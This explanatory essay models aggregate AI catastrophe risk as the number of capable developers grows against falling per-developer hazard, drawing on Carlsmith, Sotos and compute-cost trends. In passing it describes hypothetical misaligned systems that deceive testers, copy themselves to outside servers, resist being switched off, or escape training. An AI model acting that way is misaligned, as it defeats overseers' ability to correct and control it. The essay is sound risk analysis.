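# Can AI safety improve faster than the number of actors able to build dangerous AI grows?

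## The argument and its premises

In one argument that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, the risk is the product of two quantities: the number of actors able to build a dangerous AI system, and the chance that each will deploy one that pursues aims its developer never intended. If the number of actors grows faster than each one's chance of failure falls, the total risk rises even though every developer becomes safer. Suppose ten developers can build such a system and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If better techniques later cut each developer's chance to 0.5%, but the number of developers grows to forty, the yearly chance of catastrophe nearly doubles, to about 18%.

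### Terms

An *actor* is an organisation, state or person that decides for itself whether to build and deploy an AI system. A company that trains its own models is an actor, and so is a hobbyist who downloads a model and runs it at home. A customer who rents a model on someone else's servers is a doubtful case, because the owner can withdraw the service. A *capable actor* is one that can build or obtain a system above a stated level of dangerous capability.

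*Misaligned deployment* means putting into use, knowingly or not, an AI system that will pursue aims its deployer did not intend, in ways that could cause catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) counts a system as deployed once it leaves the laboratory and gains influence over the real world. He also includes "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment before anyone has decided to release it. A forum *Summary* of his argument compares a misaligned system to an employee who tries to embezzle from the firm, rather than one who does the job badly.

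In a misaligned deployment, a logistics firm might hand its purchasing to an AI system that passed every test, only for the system to use its money and network access to copy itself to outside servers and try to stop anyone from switching it off. *Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about, as when a terrorist group asks a model for help in making a pathogen and gets it. The model in that case does what its user wants. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog essay on ways AI could go wrong, also lists catastrophic misuse separately from misalignment and loss of control. If a firm suspects its system is misaligned and deploys it anyway, hoping to profit before the trouble starts, it is being reckless, but this still counts as a misaligned deployment rather than misuse.

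AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, includes a related argument about misuse in its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The argument is that new technologies may give small groups extreme destructive power without giving everyone else a defence, and that some people would like to destroy humanity or would risk it for other ends. Both arguments involve many actors, a few of whom are dangerous, but the argument about misaligned deployment can hold even if every actor means well.

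The *per-actor hazard* is the chance per year that one capable actor causes a catastrophic misaligned deployment. The *aggregate hazard* is the yearly rate of catastrophe from all capable actors, roughly their number times the average per-actor hazard. For the ten developers, this gives 10%, close to the exact 9.6%.

### Where the argument comes from

Carlsmith's report sets out six steps by which AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the whole chain at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised that to more than 10%. The number of actors comes up partway through, when he asks why anyone would deploy a misaligned system at all. (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an academic review of arguments for catastrophic risk, also discuss why people might build and deploy such systems anyway.)

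Carlsmith thinks hardly anyone would deliberately deploy a system that visibly misbehaves, because it would be useless to them. He worries about systems that do well in testing. Whether an actor deploys one depends partly on its beliefs about the system, which are shaped by how hard the actor looked for problems, how closely the tests resembled real use, and whether the system deceived its testers. It also depends on what the actor stands to gain, such as profit, power or keeping up with a rival. Even an actor that suspects a problem may deploy the system, expecting to make money before the problem appears or to contain it when it does.

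Carlsmith writes that once some actors can build such systems, more and more will become able to, unless somebody works to prevent it. Without coordination, they will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives. Some will be overconfident about their systems, while others will tolerate more risk or operate where no regulator or court can reach them. So "even if many actors are adequately cautious and responsible, some plausibly won't be." The number of developers would matter little, however, if alignment turned out to be so easy that careless developers achieved it without trying.

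Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, had already described an extreme version. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In Bergal's scenario a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Several conditions would make this particularly likely:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
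- Progress depends on software more than on computing power.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is more of a straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
- Organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long, whether because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it.

Bergal adds a related case in which safe AGI comes first but gives its owners too little defensive advantage to protect anyone from the unsafe AGI that follows.

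Readers of Bergal's post disagreed about whether there would ever be many actors able to build AGI. One objected that a couple of people will be able to build it before many can, and that one of them probably will, after which things get much better or much worse very quickly. Someone replied that if an actor able to build unaligned AGI has on average a 1% chance of doing so, the first case arrives when about a hundred actors have the ability. In another comment, a reader recalled conversations with two people who wanted to build AGI, one of whom was "prepared to walk over bodies" for it, but more or less admitted that this was a sample of only two.

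This seems to me the wrong place to look for evidence on the 1%, but the exchange does locate a crux.

If the per-actor hazard is high, the first few capable actors determine the outcome, and later growth in their number hardly matters. If it is very low, the number has to become very large before the risk is serious. The argument from growing numbers is strongest between those extremes. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the hazard near the high end. He expects an unaligned system at a dangerous level of intelligence to kill everyone, so for him the spread of the ability mainly sets a deadline. He says that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at those figures.

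In an introductory essay for BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, the AI Safety Fundamentals team expects a delay between when some organisation learns to build powerful AI and when one learns to build it safely, partly because researchers may need the risky systems in order to study the problem. If the ability to build unsafe AI also spreads quickly, many actors will be able to deploy catastrophic AI by mistake before anyone knows how to make it safe. Once the delay ends, the risk may fall considerably, since actors will have less reason to deploy unsafe AI and safe AI may make society more resilient.

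On this view, the length of the delay matters as much as the number of actors. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of catastrophe is about 26% over three years and about 63% over ten. The team acknowledges in a footnote that its factors don't quite multiply. One reason is that multiplying two hundred developers by 1% would give 200%, whereas the true chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 87%.

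### Sotos's model

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, offers a mathematical version of the idea from a different field. He asks how long a civilisation lasts once biotechnology gives many actors the means to end it, and whether this might explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. His model has two parameters. E is the number of entities (individuals, coalitions, states) that control a means of ending civilisation, and P is the probability per year that a given entity triggers it. The model assumes that the entities act independently and that the first trigger ends the civilisation.

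One entity gets through a year without a trigger with probability 1 − P. All E of them do so with probability (1 − P)^E, and the chance C(y) that civilisation survives y years is therefore

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting C(y) to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very nearly −P, and the expression shrinks to

median survival ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

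The ten developers at 1% have a median of about seven years, and the forty at 0.5% have a median of about three and a half. When P is small, the median depends only on P multiplied by the number of entities. A million entities, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year, therefore have a median of about 700 years, the same as one entity with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The median can also give false comfort, because cumulative risk reaches 1% about seventy times sooner, after about ten years if the median is 700.

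Sotos had some data for E. He counted about 180,000 people who had each authored at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and used that count as a rough guide to how many people could exploit a future civilisation-ending method. For nuclear weapons he put E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He had no comparable data for P. The values in his examples are assumptions, and the survival times are no more reliable than those assumptions.

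The model needs some adjustment to fit misaligned AI. P covers every reason for a trigger, intended or not, including hatred, mental illness, ineptitude and unsafe design. The per-actor hazard covers only unintended triggers. Sotos also holds E and P constant, which he admits is unlikely in any real civilisation, but the argument about AI depends on how fast they change.

### Five premises

To get from these ingredients to the conclusion that total risk will rise, the argument needs five premises:

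1. The number of capable actors grows.
2. The hazard among the least careful actors falls more slowly than that number grows.
3. Failures at different actors are largely independent.
4. One failure is enough, because others cannot contain it.
5. Nobody halts the spread of the capability.

The number of capable actors depends on where one sets the threshold for capability. A commenter under Bergal's post imagined one AGI that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly worse systems at $100 million each, and a million slightly worse again at $10,000 each. If a different actor runs each system, lowering the threshold to include all three tiers raises the count from one to more than a million. The premise concerns how many actors, over time, reach a fixed threshold, the level at which a system becomes dangerous. The AI Safety Fundamentals team cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model,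 as early evidence that this number grows. Huawei researchers released a model of comparable size about a year later, and within another half-year roughly six developers had one. Size is only a rough measure of capability, though, and the team notes that some researchers judged the Chinese models to perform well below GPT-3.

The least careful actors, meaning the capable actors with the highest per-actor hazard, whatever their motives, matter because they can account for most of the total hazard. If nine developers each have a hazard of 0.1% a year and a tenth has a hazard of 5%, the aggregate is about 5.9%, and making the nine perfectly safe would lower it only to 5%. In the limiting case, described by Sotos, a single entity certain to trigger the catastrophe reduces the survival time to zero, however restrained the rest are. Progress at the best laboratories is therefore weak evidence about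 the aggregate hazard unless it reaches the worst ones. According to Carlsmith, actors who spend less on alignment may have more left over to scale up their systems, but responsibility also tends to go with money and talent, which would keep some careless actors from being able to build dangerous AI.

The example of the ten developers assumed that their failures were independent. If all ten used the same method, and it either worked for all or failed for all, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 1% instead of 9.6%. Carlsmith names one source of such correlation, the underlying difficulty of alignment, which all developers share.

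The claim that one failure is enough is the most demanding of the five. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system seeking power and stop it. A laboratory that catches its system opening a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is much harder to remove. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a careful developer with a weak, safe system cannot stop the next developer from building a dangerous one, and that a system strong enough to prevent this would itself be dangerous to run. Sotos treats good defences as reducing E, because they leave fewer entities with a means that works.

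The argument can still hold if this premise is weakened somewhat. If others contain nine in ten failures, the total hazard falls to a tenth, but enough growth in the number of actors could still make up the difference. Carlsmith also describes a slower route to catastrophe, through the combined effects of many misaligned systems, none of which would be fatal alone.

Carlsmith includes the last premise as a condition in his forecast that the number of capable actors will grow "absent active efforts to the contrary". Yudkowsky doubts that such efforts can do more than delay this growth. He writes that even if every powerful actor held back, weaker ones would eventually gain the ability, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. The AI Safety Fundamentals team is more hopeful. It lists nonproliferation, which slows the spread of the ability, along with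 deterrence and better information about the risks, which would reduce the danger from actors who already have it. Faster safety research would shorten the dangerous period. Delay is more useful on this view than on Yudkowsky's, because safety research may produce a remedy in the meantime.

Carlsmith warns against trusting the pattern too far. He writes that similar abstract dynamics plausibly apply in many industries, and that the safety problems they cause are an empirical question. Drug companies compete hard and gain from being first, yet their industry has seen no race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces raised minimum safety standards. Aircraft makers have strong financial reasons of their own to be careful. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Multiplying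 the number of aircraft by the crash rate of an early model would have forecast far more deaths than occurred.

But those industries learned from their accidents. Planes crashed and rockets exploded before safety reached its present level, and those failures did not resist correction. If a single AI failure can be impossible to contain, developers lose much of that chance to learn. Carlsmith also makes a less comforting comparison, to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on warming in the 1980s. Emissions were still an unsolved problem when he wrote in 2021, which he blamed partly on the large number of actors involved.

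## When falling risk per actor outweighs a growing number of actors

Sotos gives every entity the same yearly chance of triggering a catastrophe. Developers differ, so a more exact calculation gives each its own. Write p_i for the chance that actor i causes a catastrophe this year. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one actor fails is

1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

where ∏ means "multiply over all actors". When the hazards are small, the product is close to e^(−Σp_i), where Σp_i is the sum of the hazards. If that sum is itself small, 1 − e^(−Σp_i) is close to Σp_i.

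The plain sum stops approximating the probability of at least one failure when it gets large, as it did for the two hundred developers at 1%. Their total of 2 is still the expected number of failures per year, and the exponential turns it into a probability of 86.5%, against an exact 86.6%. *The Poisson Binomial Distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019), a review of the mathematics of independent trials with unequal probabilities, states that this kind of approximation is good when the sum of the squared probabilities is much smaller than the sum of the probabilities. Here the two sums are 0.02 and 2. An actor almost certain to fail would make the approximation inaccurate, but at least one failure would then be almost certain anyway.

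Hazards also add up over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing laboratories, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month, which accumulates to 0.12 over a year. The chance of getting through a period without a catastrophe (survival) is e^(−accumulated hazard), so the chance of a catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

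### The break-even condition

Let the number of capable actors start at N₀ and grow at a continuous rate g, while the average per-actor hazard starts at p₀ and falls at a rate s. After t years the number is N₀e^(gt) and the hazard is p₀e^(−st). Multiplying them gives the aggregate hazard:

aggregate hazard = N₀ × p₀ × e^((g − s)t)

The aggregate rises if g is larger than s, falls if s is larger than g, and stays constant at break-even, when the two are equal.

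Doubling times are easier to picture than continuous rates. If the number doubles every D years and the hazard halves every V years, then g is 0.69/D and s is 0.69/V, and the aggregate doubles every T years, where

1/T = 1/D − 1/V

A negative T means that the aggregate hazard halves every |T| years. To keep the aggregate hazard from rising, the hazard per actor must halve at least as often as the number of actors doubles.

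The table starts from ten actors at 1% a year and lets their number double every two years. These rates are illustrations, not measurements.

| Per-actor hazard halves every | Aggregate hazard | Survival over ten years | Survival in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | doubles every 6 years | 15% | 0% |
| 2 years | stays at 10% a year | 37% | 0% |
| 18 months | halves every 6 years | 55% | 42% |
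| 1 year | halves every 2 years | 76% | 75% |

When the hazard per actor halves every three years, each actor is about ten times safer after a decade, and someone who visited any one developer would see steady, impressive progress. But by then there are 320 actors, and the aggregate hazard has risen from 10% a year to about 32%.

Sotos works out the special case in which the number of entities grows and P stays fixed, so that s is zero. In his example, growth of 1% a year cuts a median survival time of 600 years to about 190. The same algebra covers a falling hazard too. If M is the median with everything held constant, and r is g − s, the median becomes

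ln(1 + r × M) / r

For the ten developers, the median survival time M is about seven years. If their number doubles every two years and safety doesn't improve, the median drops to three and a half years. With the same growth in developers, the median is about five years if each developer's hazard halves every three years, and about fourteen if it halves every 18 months. If the hazard halves every year, the formula has no solution, because the probability of survival never falls to one half.

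### How much risk remains when safety wins

Once s exceeds g, the aggregate hazard shrinks towards zero, but the hazard accumulated on the way down still counts. Adding it up over all future years gives

total future hazard = N₀ × p₀ / (s − g)

If per-actor hazard halves every 18 months, this comes to 0.87, and the chance of long-run survival is 42%. If it halves every year, the figure is 0.29, and the chance of survival is 75%. So even when safety research comfortably outpaces the spread of the technology, the chance of catastrophe can still be one in four. Per-actor hazard would have to halve slightly more often than every six and a half months to bring the total risk below 10% from the same starting point.

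The starting level matters as much as the margin. If each of the ten actors began with a risk of 0.2% instead of 1%, halving each actor's risk every 18 months would give a long-run survival probability of about 84%. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a blog post that applies mortality-table methods to human extinction, points out that an early cut in hazard improves the later outlook more than an equal cut made late. If the aggregate hazard is otherwise constant at 10% a year, halving it immediately raises ten-year survival from 37% to 61%, while halving it after five years raises it only to 47%.

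Even if the hazard keeps falling, the chance of long-run survival can be zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite. With constant exponential rates, it is finite whenever s exceeds g, but with slower kinds of change it may not be. In one of their examples, a danger grows as (1 + t)^k while a protective factor multiplies it by (1 + t)^(−2). If k is 1.5, the hazard falls forever, in proportion to 1/√(1 + t), but cumulative risk still grows without limit. A hazard that started at 10% a year would fall to about 1% after a century, but the chance of surviving that century would be about 16%. The chance of surviving a thousand years would be 0.2%.

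Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this framework to argue that speeding up all technology generally lowers long-run risk, because civilisation spends less time in each dangerous state. The model here gives the same result in some cases. Doubling both g and s in the 18-month case halves the total future hazard and raises long-run survival from 42% to 65%. In the losing case, where hazard per actor halves only every three years, long-run survival is zero at either speed, but doubling both rates cuts ten-year survival from 15% to 2%. Speeding up the spread of the capability without speeding up safety raises risk in every case, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner restrict their result to balanced acceleration.

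### Why averages mislead

The break-even condition assumes that all actors improve at the same rate. The ten actors could instead fall into two groups of five, with every actor starting at a 1% hazard. The careful actors halve their hazard every year, and their number stays at five. The careless actors stay at 1%, and their number doubles every two years.

After four years, the five careful actors have a hazard of about 0.06% each, or 0.3% together. The careless actors now number twenty, with a combined hazard of 20%. The total hazard has doubled, but a survey of the industry would show an improvement of a fifth, because the average across all twenty-five actors has fallen to about 0.8%.

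The early figures are even more misleading, because the aggregate hazard falls to about 9.5% over the first eight months, while the careful group improves faster than the careless one grows. It is back at 10% after about 17 months and keeps rising. The average hazard per actor falls to about 0.75% around the second year, then climbs back towards 1% because the careless make up a growing share of actors, although no actor has become more dangerous. If the careful five had been perfectly safe from the first day, the chance of survival over the four years would have risen only from 61% to 65%.

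Each group has its own g and s, and in the long run total risk grows at the rate of the group with the largest g − s. The break-even condition therefore has to hold for every group, including any that are too small to notice at first.

Newcomers can cause the same trouble even if nobody is permanently careless. In the formula for two constant rates, a developer that enters in year eight starts with the hazard that everyone else has reached by then, as if it had inherited eight years of safety work. If instead every newcomer starts at 1% and halves its own hazard yearly from the day it enters, the aggregate hazard of the growing group is

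10% × (⅓ × 2^(t/2) + ⅔ × 2^(−t))

The second term shrinks toward zero, while the first grows at the same rate as the number of actors. After four years the aggregate risk is nearly 14% a year, compared with 2.5% if the newcomers had inherited what the others knew. Faster learning by each actor lowers the first term's coefficient but not its growth rate. Only passing safety methods from old actors to new ones can change that rate, which seems harder than doing good safety research at the leading laboratories.

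### The effect of spread in P

Sotos remarks that spread in P always lowers survival. He is right about differences between actors. The chance that nobody fails is the product of the terms 1 − p_i, and the product of positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. Hoeffding (1956) proved more generally, in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, that for a fixed expected number of successes (here, catastrophes), the actual number varies most when every trial has the same chance. If one actor is certain to fail each year and nine never do, there is exactly one failure every year.

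However, the effect of unequal hazards is tiny unless some hazards are large. If ten actors each have a 1% annual hazard, the probability that they all get through a year is 90.4%. If one actor has a 10% hazard and the others have none, it is 90.0%. Over ten years, the probabilities are 36.6% and 34.9%. Careless actors matter mainly because their hazard may not fall and their number may grow, and much less because hazards are unequal.

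Uncertainty about a P that all actors share has the opposite effect, raising the expected chance of survival. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, giving each of the ten actors an annual hazard of 0.1%, or hard, giving each 1.9%. The average hazard is still 1%, but the chance of surviving ten years is about 90% if alignment is easy and 15% if it is hard. The mean of those is 53%, compared with 37% for a known hazard of 1%.

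*Hazard and Survival*, a blog post about tumours, explains why with a simpler example. A patient whose tumour has a known 2% yearly chance of turning malignant has a 67% chance of going twenty years without malignancy. If the yearly chance is either 1% or 3%, and the patient considers both equally likely, that rises to 68%. Each year without malignancy is evidence for the lower rate, so the expected hazard for the following year falls slightly, even though nothing in the patient's body has changed. Similarly, some years without an AI catastrophe would be a reason to lower one's estimate of the per-actor hazard, but only modestly if there were few capable actors in those years.

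The relative gap widens with time. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, which discusses how people and animals value delayed rewards, describes a result by Sozou: for one particular distribution of possible hazards with mean k, the probability of surviving t years is 1/(1 + kt), compared with e^(−kt) if the hazard is known to be k. With a mean aggregate hazard of 10% a year, the probability of survival is 50% after ten years and 9% after a century. If the hazard were known to be 10%, those figures would be 37% and less than one in ten thousand.

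The question that led Sotos to his model, why astronomers see no other civilisations, provides a more dramatic case. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) multiply nine unknown factors to get the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about a hundred with intelligent life, and the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10^(−44). If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2 with equal likelihood, its average is still 0.1, but the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21%.

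So multiplying a best guess for the per-actor hazard by a large number of actors and a long period does not show that catastrophe is nearly certain, because it treats the guess as a known constant. Accounting for uncertainty about the hazard raises the estimated chance of survival, but only because the hazard may have been low from the start. If the hazard is in fact high, that uncertainty doesn't make anyone safer.

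Shared uncertainty can also lower survival. Suppose the uncertainty is about s, the speed at which safety improves, and hazard is equally likely to halve every three years or every year. If hazard halved at the average of those two rates, once every 18 months, long-run survival would be 42%. Averaging survival across the two cases gives only 37%, because long-run survival is zero in the slow case and the gain in the fast case doesn't make up for it. Over ten years, survival is 55% at the average rate and 45% when averaged across the two cases.

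### Where constant rates break down

The number of actors cannot double forever. Ten actors doubling every two years would outnumber the present population of the world in about sixty years, and Sotos warns that unbounded growth makes his variant nonsensical. If the number levels off while hazard per actor keeps falling, long-run survival becomes possible, but its probability depends on how much risk has accumulated by then. In the case where hazard per actor halves every three years, halting growth after ten years, at 320 actors, raises the probability of long-run survival from zero to only about 4%. Halting it after four years, at 40 actors, raises the probability to about 30%.

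Hazard per actor may also stop falling, because some accidents might come from plain human error or from features of a system that no test can reveal. If the most favourable row of the table, with yearly halving, is given a floor of 0.01% a year per actor, the actors reach it after about six and a half years, when there are a hundred of them and the aggregate hazard is down to 1% a year. From then on the aggregate doubles every two years along with the number of actors, and it is back at 10% about thirteen years after the start. If the number of actors also stopped growing at a hundred, the aggregate would stay at 1% a year and the median survival time from that point would be about seventy years, though the long-run chance of survival would still be zero.

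Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason for more optimism about s. In their model, a richer society has more to lose and gives up less by spending on safety, so under the best policy hazard can rise at first and then fall, even when technology alone keeps making the world more dangerous. An estimate of s from the early years would then be too low. But the model has one planner choosing for the whole of civilisation. When many capable actors each make their own choice, the poorest or most hurried may never reach the point where spending on safety seems worthwhile.

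The level of capability at which a system becomes dangerous may also move, and the systems themselves keep changing. Gan's model separates the danger of a given capability from the knowledge that reduces it. With the assumed numbers, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36, equivalent to halving it every eight months. Yet capability climbs so quickly in the model that three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months of an eighteen-month period. Gan presents these figures as a scenario and not as estimates, but they show that a laboratory can make any given system steadily safer while the systems it actually runs become more dangerous. (Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance towards a safety threshold that itself rises.)

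The number of actors able to build dangerous AI depends on how capable a system must be to be dangerous, and a change in that threshold can affect the number more than the arrival of new actors does. Better defences might raise the threshold, so that some actors would no longer count even though they had changed nothing. If somebody finds a way to make a weaker and cheaper system dangerous, every actor that already has such a system is immediately added to the total.

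## How many actors can build dangerous AI, and how falling costs raise the number

Applying the break-even condition requires a value for g, the rate at which the number of capable actors grows. That number depends on who counts as capable. A few organisations can match the best current AI system. More can match the best system from three years ago, and still more can run a system that someone else trained.

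### Three ways of counting

Actors at the frontier can build a system about as capable as the best in existence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, and the best score was rising by about 0.55 units a year. So the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were probably only months apart.

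The supply of computing power, or compute, limits how many developers can train models at the largest scale. Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that if a year's largest training run uses half of all the compute that went into that year's released models, at most two developers can have trained at that scale. If it uses 5%, the limit is twenty. By their figures, the share was 46% in 2020 and about 10% in 2024, which raised the limit from two to about ten.

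The first premise of the argument is about the number of actors able to build AI above a fixed level of capability. A system that could cause a catastrophe this year does not become harmless because a better one appears next year, though the better one may help with defence. So the number of actors above the fixed level can grow quickly while the number at the frontier stays the same.

The largest group is actors who can adapt or run a model that someone else trained. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year, though Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Smaller models run on cheaper machines, and Puri estimates that ten second-hand data-centre chips, costing a few thousand dollars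 in all, could power any of the fraud and disinformation campaigns in the study. Those campaigns fall far short of catastrophe, so the study is better evidence of how cheap models are to run than of how dangerous small models are.

An actor can reach a given level of capability by four routes:

- It can train a model from scratch, which takes the most money, data and skill.
- It can download an open-weight model and train it further.
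- It can use a stronger model's outputs to train a weaker one, a technique known as distillation.
- It can steal a finished model.

Distillation can take very little compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it imitated for 3% of the compute. But distillation, adaptation and theft all require someone else to have trained a model first, so they mostly help later actors.

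### The access effect and the performance effect

A training run turns money into computation, and computation into performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) writes each step as a function. Hardware price-performance, f_h, gives the number of operations, b, that i dollars buy. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, gives the performance, p, that those operations produce if there is enough training data.

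b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Putting the two together gives the performance that a sum of money buys, which they call compute investment efficiency, f_c:

p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Training a model gets cheaper as chips perform more operations per dollar and as better methods reduce the number of operations needed. If, over two years, chips come to perform twice as many operations per dollar and better methods cut the operations needed to a ninth, the cost of training the same model falls from $18 million to $1 million.

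An improvement in f_c lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it (the *access effect*). It also increases the performance that a fixed budget can buy, which helps the largest spenders stay ahead (the *performance effect*).

Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors: a large investor working at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little money. At first none of them can build a system with a given dangerous ability. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to build one, then the company, and eventually the individual, which brings the number of actors able to build it to three. By then the large investor, still alone at the frontier, has a more powerful system, possibly with new dangers that the other two actors' systems will pose later.

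The cost of training AI to a given level of performance has fallen. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further investment can improve them very little, and latecomers catch up. On other tasks, abilities can appear abruptly. Pilz and colleagues mention three-digit addition, at which language models improved sharply with a small increase in scale. If a dangerous ability appears this way, an actor could gain it without expecting to.

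### How fast training gets cheaper

Hardware improves more slowly than algorithms, and its progress is better measured. Between 2006 and 2021, the price-performance of chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. Most estimates of algorithmic progress are higher, but they vary widely.

The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance has fallen about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which studied language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text in its training data. It assumes that better methods make each model behave as if it were larger and had more data, by a factor that grows steadily each year, and fits that growth rate to the historical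 record. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, for a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold.

A later calculation with more data gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The method also falsely assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any moment.

Ho and colleagues get a central estimate of about 6 times a year from their capability scale. They use the equation

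C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in a generation share one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But small changes in k make a large difference. The Llama 2 models alone give 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

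The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, examined how quickly other developers catch up once one has reached a given level of AI capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of scores on a combined benchmark index and tracks the smallest amount of training compute that had been enough to reach each score by each date. It then fits a line to the records for each score. The compute required falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of nearly 60 on a weighted average of the lines.

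*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls, but some of its trend lines are based on only two or three models. One score level gave a fall of about twofold a year and another gave 30,000-fold. The three levels with more than two years of data gave between 9-fold and 16-fold, which seems a better guide than the headline figure of 60. The post's overall guess for the coming year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable because its results varied so widely with choices that shouldn't matter, but still predicted that one particular score would need only about a thirteenth as much compute a year later.

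Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because latecomers can use distillation and already know that the capability is achievable. The rate of catching up is also more relevant to how many actors are above a fixed capability level. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress, each about 3 or 4 times a year, but criticises their apparent agreement because some concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of using one. After surveying the literature, Epoch AI guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

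Savings from better hardware and better algorithms compound. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run, and somebody wants to repeat the result three years later. If hardware price-performance doubles every two years, better chips alone make the run 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times cheaper. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, the cost falls by a further factor of 27, to about $13 million.

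| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of repeating a $1 billion run after three years |
|---|---|
| none | $354 million |
| 3 times | $13 million |
| 6 times | $1.6 million |
| 10 times | $350,000 |
| 16 times | $86,000 |
| 60 times | $1,600 |

The bottom rows are hard to believe, since no one has seen costs at a single level fall sixtyfold a year for three years in a row. But respectable central estimates already give costs as different as $13 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford, and $1.6 million, which a moderately rich individual could afford.

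### Whether small developers gain as much

Most of this evidence comes from fairly large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested well-known improvements on small models. They removed features from a modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. For most features, the increase was less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by about a factor of 8, including the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, on which current language models are based. Even with an allowance for improvements they didn't test, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100, far below 22,000.

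Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scales. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the scale of notable models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012. They attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. For a run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, a decade of better algorithms may have yielded only a 20-fold gain, compared with about 32-fold from hardware.

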